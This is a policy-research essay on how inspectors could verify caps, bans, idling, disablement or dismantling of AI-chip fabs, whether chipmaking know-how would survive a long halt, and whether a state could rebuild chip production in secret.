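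In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would add permanent cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. They count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips, so an agency could keep inspectors at all of them.

Fab software already logs the machines that each batch of wafers passes through, because engineers need this history when something goes wrong. The trade association SEMI describes plans to extend such records from the raw wafer to the finished device, with digital signatures and independent audits. The plans are meant to catch counterfeit chips, but arms inspectors could use the same records to check that the blank wafers coming in match the finished and scrapped wafers going out. This method resembles the uranium accounts in South Africa, and like them it cannot give an exact count.

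Watching the gate, as American inspectors did at Votkinsk, would work badly at a chip plant. The Votkinsk inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but a standard wafer carrier is a plastic box that one person can lift. It holds 25 wafers, each with room for about 60 of the largest AI processors, so a single box could hold about 1,500 processors.

### Capping production

A cap is the mildest of the five options. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would let the governments that lead the coalition limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Owners could still replace ageing chips and expand modestly, but the limit would stop a country from building up enough capacity to race ahead if it left the treaty.

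Inspectors would have to count wafers accurately. At a plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month, a one percent error could miss 1,000 wafers, enough for 60,000 large AI processors. If two-thirds of those worked, the owner would gain 40,000 unrecorded processors every month. Counting the lithography machines isn't enough, because that gives only the plant's maximum output, and the owner decides how much to use them.

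A fab could cheat most easily by recording good wafers as scrap. Accidents would make the false records harder to detect, since a single power cut can ruin or damage tens of thousands of wafers. A customer could also cheat without the fab's knowledge. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in 2026 that Chinese firms use shell companies to get past chipmakers' customer checks. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon from TSMC inside, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

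A capped plant is still running, so its owner can raise output by putting more wafers into the line, without restarting anything. The first extra AI chips come out of packaging and testing about four to six months later.

### Banning AI chips while other chips continue

Under the second option, a fab would turn away AI orders and keep making phone processors and other chips. Consumers would lose the least this way, but inspectors would have to tell AI chips from the others on the same production line.

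Scher and colleagues write that AI and phone chips are "easily differentiated", but the same document also mentions the difficulty of judging a chip's function from "outward characteristics". These statements can both be true, because an engineer with a finished chip and a microscope would rarely confuse the two, while an inspector watching closed boxes of wafers go by would learn almost nothing. The draft treaty also says that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced ones, and for most purposes it counts total computing capacity instead.

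The most obvious difference between AI chips and phone processors is size. The silicon die in Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A phone processor's die is usually around 100 square millimetres. But designers can divide a large processor into smaller dies. AMD's MI300X, an AI chip from 2023, combines eight processor dies, each not much bigger than the one in a phone.

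Memory connections are a better clue. The H100 exchanges data with its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) over more than 5,000 parallel lines, while a typical phone processor has 64. Under a microscope, the circuits for these lines appear as wide strips along the edges of the die. This test can fail too. In the MI300X, those circuits are on separate dies that TSMC makes with an older process, so an inspector at the leading-edge fab would see a small die with no HBM connection.

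The remaining clue on the die is its arithmetic circuits. AI processors devote much of their area to repeated blocks that multiply matrices, but phone processors also have some of these blocks, for jobs such as improving photographs. Inspectors would need an agreed limit on how much matrix arithmetic a die could do for its size, and designers would probably design chips just under it.

The best place to look for all these features may be the masks. Inspectors could register the approved masks and check that the fab used no others, which would be far easier than examining every wafer. The owner could still smuggle in an unregistered set, so inspectors would also have to compare random samples of finished dies with the registered designs.

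### Would controlling HBM and packaging be enough?

Inspectors could skip the processor fabs and watch only the later steps, where phone processors and AI chips differ more. A phone processor goes into a small, cheap package, while most AI chips need dense packaging that only a few plants can do.

HBM is particularly useful for inspectors to count because each chip needs several stacks. If a leading AI chip uses eight, a cheat who wanted 10,000 chips would have to divert 80,000 stacks as well as the processors. Few consumer products use HBM, so strict controls would affect fewer people. Memory makers start HBM on the same production lines as ordinary memory, so inspectors could concentrate on the later stacking steps.

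However, some AI chips don't use HBM. The American company Groq designed one that keeps its data in memory on the processor itself. Gaming graphics cards use a different kind of memory and can also train AI models, though they are inefficient when thousands have to work together. The leading companies buy HBM because these alternatives are mostly worse for the largest training runs, but a long ban would give designers a strong incentive to improve them.

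A government could also stockpile millions of AI dies if nobody watched the processor fabs. The dies would be useless without memory and packaging, but a government that later left the agreement would only need to add those.

Controlling HBM and packaging would therefore probably stop production of most AI chips of today's kind for a few years. A longer ban would also need inspectors in the processor fabs. Even then, a plant that had obeyed the ban could start making AI wafers as soon as it had the masks. If inspectors had destroyed the masks, a new set would take some weeks to make and cost perhaps tens of millions of dollars, which is little for this industry.

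### Idling a fab

Inspectors don't have to tell one chip from another when a fab is idle, because it makes none. They could seal the machines and the rails that carry wafers, install cameras, and separately meter the electricity and gases that the lithography machines use. To cheat, an owner would have to run a few machines in a corner of the plant and explain the power they used.

The owner would have a plausible explanation for running the machines, because they deteriorate if they stand idle for long periods. Engineers would want to run test wafers through them now and then to check that they still worked. Inspectors would have to agree on a reasonable number of test wafers, count them and perhaps watch the owner destroy them.

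A planned stop would be gradual unless the owner threw away a very large number of half-finished chips. Wafers spend about three months in a leading fab, so the owner would otherwise stop adding new ones and wait for the line to empty.

A shutdown in Texas in 2021 shows how long a restart can take after a short stop. In mid-February, a winter storm overwhelmed the state's power grid and forced Samsung to shut its Austin plant. Fortune (2021) reported that Samsung had some warning and was able to protect its equipment and the wafers in production. The research firm TrendForce expected the plant to need at least a week to return to full operation, according to Evertiq. Power came back on 20 February, but KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze* reported that the plant was only close to normal in late March.

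Samsung needed most of that time for inspection and testing, according to Verdict. Data Center Dynamics reported that the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung 300 to 400 billion won ($270 million to $360 million). These losses came from a sudden stop at a busy plant, so a planned restart might cost less.

The chipmaker NXP also had to close its two Austin fabs. It says restarts are slow because if any utility fails, even for a fraction of a second, the plant's systems pause and staff have to recheck all the equipment and product. NXP had never had a complete shutdown like this in more than 30 years in the city.

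The other accident was a fire on 19 March 2021 at Renesas' Naka factory in Japan, which makes chips for cars. Firefighters put it out in under six hours, but it damaged machines and contaminated the clean room. Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021) reported that the clean room was running again on 9 April. Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) reported that production resumed on 17 April and returned to its pre-fire level on 24 June, 14 weeks after the fire. Evertiq's *The final piece of equipment arrives at Renesas Naka factory* reported that production had reached about 88 percent of that level by the end of May. Carmakers were desperate for chips that spring, and outside companies sent people to help, so this was probably about as fast as such a repair can go.

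Neither plant was at the leading edge. Samsung's made chips of 14 nanometres and above, which don't need EUV machines. The closest evidence from a leading fab comes from the strong earthquake that hit Taiwan in April 2024. TSMC said more than 70 percent of its equipment was working again within ten hours, though that interruption was much milder.

In all three cases the staff had stayed and the owner wanted to reopen immediately. A few months is a fair estimate for restarting a fab that has kept its clean room running and most of its staff. No leading fab seems to have restarted after several years idle, so any estimate for one that has been shut for five years is a guess.

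### Disabling the machines

Disablement tries to replace that guess with a known delay, and EUV machines are the natural target.

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that TSMC and ASML could remotely disable chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. The South China Morning Post also published the story, as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*. According to the version in the Bangkok Post, ASML had reassured Dutch officials about its ability to do this, and the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. TNW (2024) adds that the shutdown could reportedly work through the software updates that the machines need during maintenance. ASML declined to comment.

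A remote switch that disables ASML's machines might be useful in an invasion, when speed matters most, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty. Inspectors can't see a software lock, so they would have to rely on ASML to confirm it, and China would reasonably ask whether the Dutch or American government could have the machines quietly unlocked. Nobody has published how long it would take to turn a locked machine back on, though it might be quick with ASML's help.

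Inspectors could remove the projection mirrors that Zeiss makes for each EUV machine, count them, and store them under seal in another country. Parts that owners replace routinely would be a worse choice because the plant might have spares. Putting the mirrors back would require specialists to realign and test each machine. Installing a new EUV machine takes several months, so six months to a year and a half seems a reasonable guess for restoring a whole fab, depending on how many specialists were available.

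Having ASML stop servicing its EUV machines would be simpler and slower. The machines need regular maintenance and would gradually fail without it. But nobody could predict when the last one would stop, and an owner could keep some running with parts taken from others.

Existing export controls haven't properly tested a servicing ban. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) complains that ASML still services machines in China, and cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old machines to make 7-nanometre chips. The House committee found that gaps in the servicing rules let Chinese fabs maintain restricted equipment. A ban would need to cover independent engineers and second-hand parts as well as ASML.

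Disabling only the EUV machines would leave another gap. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI chips. A halt that covered China would therefore have to disable many DUV machines too. Those machines also make chips for cars and household appliances, so disabling them would hurt many more industries than disabling EUV machines would.

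### Dismantling a fab

Inspectors have the most experience with dismantling, which chemical weapons inspectors did at dozens of factories. They would list every important machine by serial number, compare the list with the suppliers' sales records, and watch each machine being destroyed. ASML's records would be especially useful because the company knows where it has installed every EUV machine.

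An owner who wanted to cheat would try to save machines rather than hide production. Used chipmaking equipment has a busy resale market, so a machine sent for scrap could end up in another fab. An EUV machine is the size of a bus and would be hard to steal, but many other machines are much smaller. MIRI's draft treaty ends monitoring once a plant has been satisfactorily decommissioned, so inspectors would have to notice any missing machines before then.

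They would also have to decide what to do with the building. In 2014 Intel put off equipping Fab 42, a nearly finished plant in Arizona. In 2017 it announced that it would spend $7 billion to complete the plant, and production began in 2020. So an experienced company with suppliers ready to help needed more than three years to turn an empty shell into a working fab. Starting without the shell would take longer, and recent leading fabs have cost around $20 billion or more.

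The table shows how long each option would probably delay AI chip production. The figures are rough estimates, except for the cases named in the last column.

| Option | Time to restart | Cost to restart | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cap | None; extra chips after 4–6 months | Very little | Normal production time |
| Ban on AI chips only | Days to weeks; first chips after 4–6 months | Up to tens of millions of dollars per design | Mask-making and normal production time |
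| Idling, clean room kept running | 1–4 months | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Austin and Naka |
| Idling for years, power off | Perhaps 1–2 years | Possibly billions | No known case |
| Disablement | Perhaps 6–18 months | Hundreds of millions or more | Installation times for EUV machines |
| Dismantling, building left | 3–4 years | At least $7 billion | Intel's Fab 42 |
| Dismantling, site cleared | 4 years or more | $20 billion or more | Recent new fabs |

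Only the first two rows include the four to six months that the first AI chips would then spend in production. The dismantling rows also assume that the suppliers are still in business. ASML sells only dozens of EUV machines a year. If a halt destroyed 300 and ASML could later make 50 a year, replacing them all would take six years.

### What would chipmakers have to reveal?

A fab's most valuable secrets are its settings for each machine, the share of its chips that work, and its customers' designs. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about TSMC's newest process. TSMC is very unlikely to welcome inspectors who answer to Beijing, and it might not want American ones either, because its competitor Intel is American.

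A state may believe that the openness it needs to prove compliance makes it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access so that they can check what the treaty requires and learn as little else as possible.

At a fab, a sealed instrument could examine a mask or a die, compare it with the agreed limits on memory connections and matrix circuits, and show only a green or red light. The owner would need to be sure that the instrument kept no images, and the inspectors that the owner hadn't rigged it. Soviet managers at Votkinsk also worried about stored X-ray images, though those revealed much less than a complete processor design would.

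*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about checking whether somebody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacturing. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends neutral verification bodies, data sharing that protects companies' privacy, and reserving the strictest checks for the most important chips.

Inspections expose fewer of a chipmaker's secrets the more completely its plant has been shut down. To check a cap or a ban on AI chips, inspectors have to study a working production line for as long as the agreement lasts. An idle plant has no customers' wafers to examine, and staff can cover the screens and clear the machines' settings before inspectors arrive. Once a plant has been dismantled, there is little left to protect. Chipmakers might therefore admit inspectors more readily to a closed plant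 than to a working one.

### How feasible do researchers think it is?

Three MIRI researchers, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), give the clearest ratings in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They grade each measure by how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technological hurdles remain, "medium" that the measure would take significant effort to implement, and "low" that it has no working prototypes.

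| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Verifiably shutting down fabs | High |
| Watching for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Inspecting working fabs | Medium |
| Controlling equipment and materials | Medium |
| Checking that new chips contain the required control mechanisms | Low |

Barnett and colleagues expect satellites and electricity monitoring to confirm a shutdown. They think rival states could verify a worldwide stop to new AI chips "with ease", and that such a stop is feasible because chip production is so expensive, large and fragile. They call these assessments preliminary.

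The order of the ratings seems right, but "high" suits a powered-down or demolished fab better than one that is idling with its clean room running. The ratings also cover only technology, and a measure with no technical hurdles can still be impossible because a government won't let inspectors in.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspections of fabs and two include production caps. Like MIRI, they consider tracking feasible because so few companies are involved, and they would stop production as a last resort if tracking failed. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may well be the hardest part for a fab in Taiwan or China.

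Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about the computing done inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious work. Inspectors at a closed fab wouldn't have to wait for that work, because they wouldn't need to know what any chip was computing.

Governments could learn a lot about inspecting fabs before they sign any agreement. Wasil and colleagues propose exercises in which one group looks for ways to hide a forbidden data centre or training run and another looks for ways to detect it. A friendly government and a willing chipmaker could run a similar exercise at an ordinary fab, with one team trying to get a box of unregistered wafers past the other.

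## Would chipmaking know-how survive a halt?

Inspectors can seal a fab's machines, but its engineers would still know how to run them. If production restarted after ten years, with or without permission, the speed of the restart would depend partly on how much of that knowledge remained and who had it.

Krueger thinks this favours a halt. He argues that no single employee knows how TSMC makes its best chips and that only the company as a team can do it. In his view, this is why Chinese industrial espionage has worked less well against TSMC than in other industries. If he is right, a government couldn't restore the industry by hiring a few experts. The experience of engineers who changed employers partly supports him. They took more know-how with them than his argument suggests, but their new employers still needed large teams and several years to use it.

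### How a fab learns

The usual measure of a fab's skill is its yield, the share of its chips that work. A new process often starts with a poor yield, and engineers raise it by finding which steps cause defects. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, wrote that many steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science", and that engineers couldn't easily repeat them on different equipment or in another building.

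Low yield raises the cost of each working chip because the manufacturer also pays to process the chips that fail. If processing each chip costs w, and a share y of the chips work, each working chip costs w/y, so losing a fifth of the yield raises the cost by a quarter. Appleyard and colleagues compared eight processes for making the same kind of memory chip. One company's poor early yield roughly doubled its costs relative to the best, and some differences remained after three years.

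In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) found that fabs learn through deliberate work on yield, not just by making more chips. Some of what engineers learned while developing a process applied only to the building where they developed it, so the company effectively lost that knowledge when it moved the process to a production fab. Companies did better when the two sites were close together and had identical equipment. Intel went furthest in this. Under its "Copy Exactly" policy, mentioned in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), it equips a new fab as a duplicate of the one where it developed the process.

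Skill is also tied to a particular generation of chip. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped only weakly with the next, and the effect was at least marginally statistically significant in only two of the seven generations they studied. They also found that memory makers learned three times as much from making one more chip themselves as from a competitor making one.

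During a halt, a company that kept making older chips would preserve little of the fine-tuning behind its newest process. But chipmakers have to replace much of that fine-tuning every few years anyway, and they know how to do it. A long halt would therefore do more damage by breaking up the teams that can learn a new process than by letting any one set of machine settings go out of date. These studies are old, and today's processes have many more steps, which probably makes experienced teams more important.

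### One engineer at three companies

Liang Mong-song's move from TSMC to Samsung is the best-known test of how much chipmaking know-how one person can take to another company. Liang, a senior research director, left TSMC in 2009 after about 17 years, taught in South Korea, and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC soon sued him. A technical comparison of the two companies' chips listed seven areas in which Samsung's process had become nearly identical to TSMC's. One was a diamond-shaped structure in the transistors. IBM, Samsung's development partner, made that structure in a different shape.

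In 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets or information about its research staff, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). The ruling came too late to help TSMC much. Samsung had already begun making chips with a new type of transistor several months before TSMC and won part of Apple's order for that year's iPhone processor, as 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business* recounts.

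Business Next, a Taiwanese magazine, probably overstates Liang's role when it credits him with pushing Samsung past TSMC almost single-handedly. Samsung already had modern fabs, thousands of engineers and IBM's help. Its lead was also brief. TSMC won all of Apple's next order, and Samsung has mostly been behind since.

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was then struggling to make 28-nanometre chips well. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, and in 2022 outside analysts found a 7-nanometre chip it had made. In a resignation letter in December 2020 (he ended up staying), Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had done in three years what would take other companies ten or more. He had good reason to exaggerate, but even by his own account he needed a large team. SMIC is still years behind TSMC. Much of that gap comes from export controls that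 have kept EUV machines out of China, so we can't infer from it how much know-how Liang was unable to bring.

Liang probably saved both companies a lot of time by knowing which approaches would work. One person can hold that kind of knowledge, but using it takes a company that can run the experiments and operate the machines.

### Samsung's memory recipe

CXMT, a Chinese memory maker founded in 2016, started with much less than Samsung or SMIC. A former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon testified that CXMT had no research institute of its own and planned from the start to use Samsung's process, according to SamMobile (2026).

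Korean prosecutors say CXMT had a written plan called Project Hefei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap*, the plan was to obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, and start making 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. The recipe lists roughly 600 steps, with the equipment and materials for each. CXMT allegedly first tried to work from its engineers' collective memory.

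Their memories seem not to have been enough. Jeon said the first recipe was poor until an engineer surnamed Park arrived, according to the Korean journalist 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. Investigators found that Park had hand-copied process information onto 12 notebook pages before leaving Samsung. Prosecutors told the court that the recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in one type of machine, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

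The defendants disagree about how much engineers can remember. Jeon told the trial court that former Samsung engineers could reconstruct the recipe from memory, then said on appeal that this was impossible. Most of the others still say they pooled their experience and didn't know about any stolen recipe. Each account helped the person giving it at the time, but the 79 extra steps are harder to explain if the engineers already remembered everything.

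In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison, and on 22 October an appeal court reduced the sentence to five, partly because he had cooperated. Either side could still appeal to the Supreme Court. An appeal court gave another former Samsung manager, surnamed Kim, six years, but in February the Supreme Court sent his case back to a lower court. Park is on the run in China.

CXMT had the recipe, experienced staff and plenty of money, yet by Chae's account it didn't begin volume production of these chips until 2023, about seven years after Park copied his notes and five years later than planned. The recipe still saved CXMT a great deal of work, since Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the process.

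CXMT is having similar trouble with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). 권 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수*, cites a Reuters report that 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM works, compared with about 70 percent of SK Hynix's. If processing costs were equal, each working CXMT stack would cost 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as one from SK Hynix. CXMT is going ahead anyway, apparently because Chinese companies struggle to buy HBM abroad. A government that broke a halt might accept similar yields, in which case lost skill would make its AI chips scarcer and more expensive but wouldn't necessarily stop production.

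### TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets

The Taiwanese case over TSMC's newest process began with a supplier rather than a rival chipmaker. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker. From August 2023, he got former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops so he could photograph the screens, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). He wanted to help his new employer win equipment orders.

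In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other former TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit T$150 million (about $5 million), and the company told Reuters that it would not appeal (Lee, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*, 2026). The Supreme Court rejected the last two appeals on 30 July (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

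Tokyo Electron doesn't make chips, so the leak is weak evidence of whether a competitor could have copied the process. It does show that part of TSMC's know-how is knowing how to use other companies' machines, which is why a supplier would want it. Suppliers also learn a lot legitimately, because their engineers install and adjust equipment at every leading chipmaker. If a halt scattered TSMC's staff but left the suppliers' service teams together, much of this knowledge would survive.

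In July 2026, Taiwan charged four former TSMC employees in its first prosecution over the theft of core chip technology for China (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). Prosecutors want a seven-year sentence for one of them, a former deputy manager who allegedly copied 21 documents while setting up a materials-analysis company in China. *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026) reports that TSMC discovered the copying itself and recovered all the documents. Neither Taiwanese case contradicts Krueger's claim that TSMC has resisted espionage better than most, though undiscovered thefts would make its record look better than it is.

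### Moving a process to Arizona

TSMC's plant in Arizona shows what it takes to transfer chipmaking know-how when its owner wants the transfer to succeed. TSMC planned to begin full production there in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed this to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and its chairman said he might have to fly people in from Taiwan (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*). The company also sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for training.

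By October 2024, early yields at TSMC's first Arizona plant had passed those of comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). The second Arizona plant had meanwhile been delayed from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. The Arizona operation lost about $1.25 billion over four years before it turned a profit, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026).

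More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went to Arizona on three-year postings. Those postings are now ending, and TrendForce expects the plant to remain short of skilled workers because few Americans have experience with this work. So even a successful transfer can leave the new site dependent on the old one for years.

Much of the early delay at TSMC's Arizona fab came from construction and labour disputes, so not all of it was time spent learning. But TSMC had advantages that nobody would have after a worldwide halt. It was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan, and its Arizona staff could call colleagues at a working fab when they had a problem.

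Japan has tried something closer to a restart. Its companies gave up developing leading-edge processors around 2010, and in 2022 several of them founded Rapidus, with government money, to make 2-nanometre chips. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to New York State to learn IBM's process and had working prototype transistors by July 2025. That is fast after such a long gap, although getting from a prototype to a good yield takes much more work. Rapidus could also learn from IBM and buy machines from ASML, whereas a global halt might leave no company able to teach.

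### Which skills would fade?

How much know-how would survive depends on which plants stay open and what they make. If fabs stopped making AI chips but continued with phone processors, their engineers would keep nearly all their skills. If the leading fabs closed and older ones stayed open, more skills would be lost. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind of skill.

| Skill | Who has it | Only AI chips stop | Leading fabs close |
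|---|---|---|---|
| Running clean rooms, etching, DUV lithography | Staff at hundreds of fabs | Persists | Persists |
| EUV lithography | A few chipmakers and ASML | Persists | Fades |
| Combining hundreds of steps into a leading-edge process | Teams at TSMC, Samsung and Intel | Persists | Fades, though older fabs do similar work |
| Building EUV machines and mirrors | ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers | Persists | Fades unless they keep building some |
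| Stacking HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Fades | Fades |
| Dense packaging | TSMC and a few others | Partly persists | Partly persists |

Nobody has measured how quickly know-how is lost after a fab closes, and the estimates for ships and aircraft, around 4 percent a month, may not apply. Fabs have one large advantage over the plant that made Fogbank, because their software already records how the machines treated each batch of wafers. But during a long halt, suppliers would change or stop making some of the special chemicals fabs use, which could cause the same trouble as Fogbank's altered ingredient.

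Most engineers who were 35 when their fab closed could return after a ten-year halt, but after thirty years they would be retired. Skill in building EUV machines might be the hardest to recover, because so few companies have it.

### What would it cost to pay chip engineers to do other work?

No one has published a count of engineers with leading-edge skills. TSMC alone employs more than 80,000 people, but many of them work in older fabs or in jobs that wouldn't help anyone restart advanced production. The estimates below cover engineers at the leading processor and HBM makers and their main equipment suppliers, and assume that governments replace the engineers' full pay and benefits.

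| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers covered | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly cost of each | $100,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Total per year | $2 billion | $7.5 billion | $20 billion |

In the middle case, one year would cost $7.5 billion, five times the $1.5 billion that the ISTC has put into redirecting weapons scientists since 1992. The difference is mostly pay. The science centres could attract a senior Soviet weapons scientist with a little over $20 a day, while $150,000 a year is about $600 per working day. Still, $7.5 billion is about 1 percent of what five American technology companies planned to invest in 2026. If governments started with full pay and cut it by a tenth of the original amount each year, the scheme would cost about $41 billion over ten years.

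Matching an engineer's old salary might not be enough, though. CXMT offered Korean staff at least double their previous pay after tax. Prosecutors say that three members of its second development team received three to five times their Samsung salaries, or 1.5 to 3 billion won (roughly $1 million to $2 million) each over four to six years. Paying all 50,000 engineers four times their normal cost would take $30 billion a year. Paying only the 2,000 whose knowledge matters most at that rate would take $1.2 billion a year, but governments would have to identify them, and engineers would have good reason to exaggerate their importance.

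Chip engineers would find new jobs more easily than Soviet weapons scientists did. Makers of older chips, solar cells and displays could hire many of them immediately. These jobs would keep their skills in practice, much as building locomotives did for Krupp's metalworkers. Governments might welcome that if they wanted to be able to restart production, an option MIRI wants to keep for when superintelligence is safe. If they wanted the closure to last, they would do better to pay engineers to retrain for unrelated work in different places.

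### Should governments watch former staff?

Krueger says monitoring former industry workers would be nothing like mass surveillance, and 50,000 people is a tiny share of the world's population. But they would be concentrated in a few cities, most of them would have done nothing wrong, and the monitoring might last for the rest of their careers. Existing restrictions are much shorter. Liang's ban from Samsung ended in 2015, and Taiwan requires people who did government-funded work on core technologies to get permission for any visit to China they make within up to three years of leaving that work.

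Monitoring might also miss its targets. Some of CXMT's Korean staff officially joined a fertiliser company or travelled to Hefei through another city, according to 채. Jeon acknowledged a company rule that staff should assume Samsung and Korean intelligence were always nearby. Staff were to send four heart symbols on the messaging app WeChat if the authorities arrested them or stopped them from travelling. South Korea takes such leaks very seriously, but investigators didn't find the key evidence until 2022, about six years after Park copied Samsung's recipe. They came across photographs of it while searching a server in a different case.

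A more basic objection is that each government would be watching its own engineers. That could stop a private company from hiring them for a secret fab, but it wouldn't stop the government itself from doing so. To catch that, international inspectors would need access to employment records and the right to interview people privately.

The evidence about teams suggests a less intrusive approach. Engineers could tell an international register once a year where they work, and inspectors could look for places where many people with complementary skills had gathered. TSMC needed more than 1,000 of its own people to start production in Arizona, and even a group a quarter of that size would be hard to explain away. The register would do little about a single adviser, and Park's 12 pages show how valuable one person can be to an existing team, so inspectors would have to look for the team and its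 machines instead.

### Could AI replace lost skill?

Chipmakers already use AI to improve yields. In *Quality and Me (Part I)*, Baudin, a former process engineer, notes that TSMC advertises machine learning among its methods. But TSMC uses it in working fabs with experienced staff, so this doesn't show that AI could replace those staff.

The closest thing to a test is a competition between engineers and algorithms, which Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research reported in *Nature* in 2023. Each contestant had to find settings for a simulated etching step that met a target, while spending as little as possible on experiments. The best engineer beat the algorithms when the algorithms started from scratch. The cheapest approach, which cut the cost by about half, was to have an expert do the rough early work and an algorithm finish it.

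Those algorithms were given no background information on chipmaking, while today's AI models have been trained on the textbooks and much of the research literature. Today's models could probably do some of the early work that needed an expert in 2023. No chipmaker seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 test in which AI brought a leading-edge process to a good yield without an experienced team, so we can only guess how much of the team AI could replace.

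Even a very capable AI model would have to wait for experimental results. Engineers can test single steps quickly, but some problems appear only after a wafer has gone through every step, which takes three months. AI would save more time if it could study a fab's old records, which contain years of experiments that would not need repeating. A government that restarted production would have AI models to study these records unless the halt had also shut down existing data centres. Negotiators would therefore need to decide what happens to the records as well as the machines, and records are much easier to copy and hide.

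## Could a state rebuild advanced chip production in secret?

A government that kept its engineers and a copy of their records would still need a factory to make chips. People who favour a halt generally think it couldn't build one without other governments noticing. The best test of this claim so far is China's attempt to make its own lithography machines. The test is imperfect because China has no duty to declare this work and no inspectors have been looking for it.

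### Why a secret fab looks impossible

A government might be able to disguise a $20 billion fab as another industrial project during the roughly four years it takes to build, but it would also need machines it can't easily buy. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. ASML's contracts bar its main suppliers from providing EUV parts to anyone else. The optics come from a Zeiss subsidiary that is 24.9 percent owned by ASML and works only with ASML. A secret fab would therefore need either machines from ASML, which knows where it has installed them, or machines from another manufacturer with its own suppliers of EUV parts.

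MIRI's Scher and Thiergart therefore consider it very difficult to build a chip supply chain covertly. Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026 that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to stay true in the coming years. But they think covert fabs will become feasible as the computing power needed to break an agreement falls.

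An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs roughly 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train, a state would need about 8,000 of these chips to train it in a year. If better algorithms cut that to 10^24 operations, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, about 80 chips would be enough. A few hundred slower chips would also work, and the state could make them with an older process and much less equipment.

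Koopmanschap and Barten add that even a small secret fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. They therefore expect inspectors to lose track of data centres before hidden fabs become a concern. That seems right, but a hidden fab would be the more serious violation in a long halt, because the chips in a hidden data centre wear out and become outdated, and a fab can keep replacing them.

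### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They had finished it early that year, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor.

*China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, by Jacobs, reports that former ASML engineers on the project worked under aliases and carried identity cards with false names. One of them recognised former co-workers who were also using assumed names. Managers told staff that nobody outside could know what they were building. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, the wider effort involved thousands of engineers. Huawei coordinated it and kept its own teams apart, so few of its employees knew the full plan.

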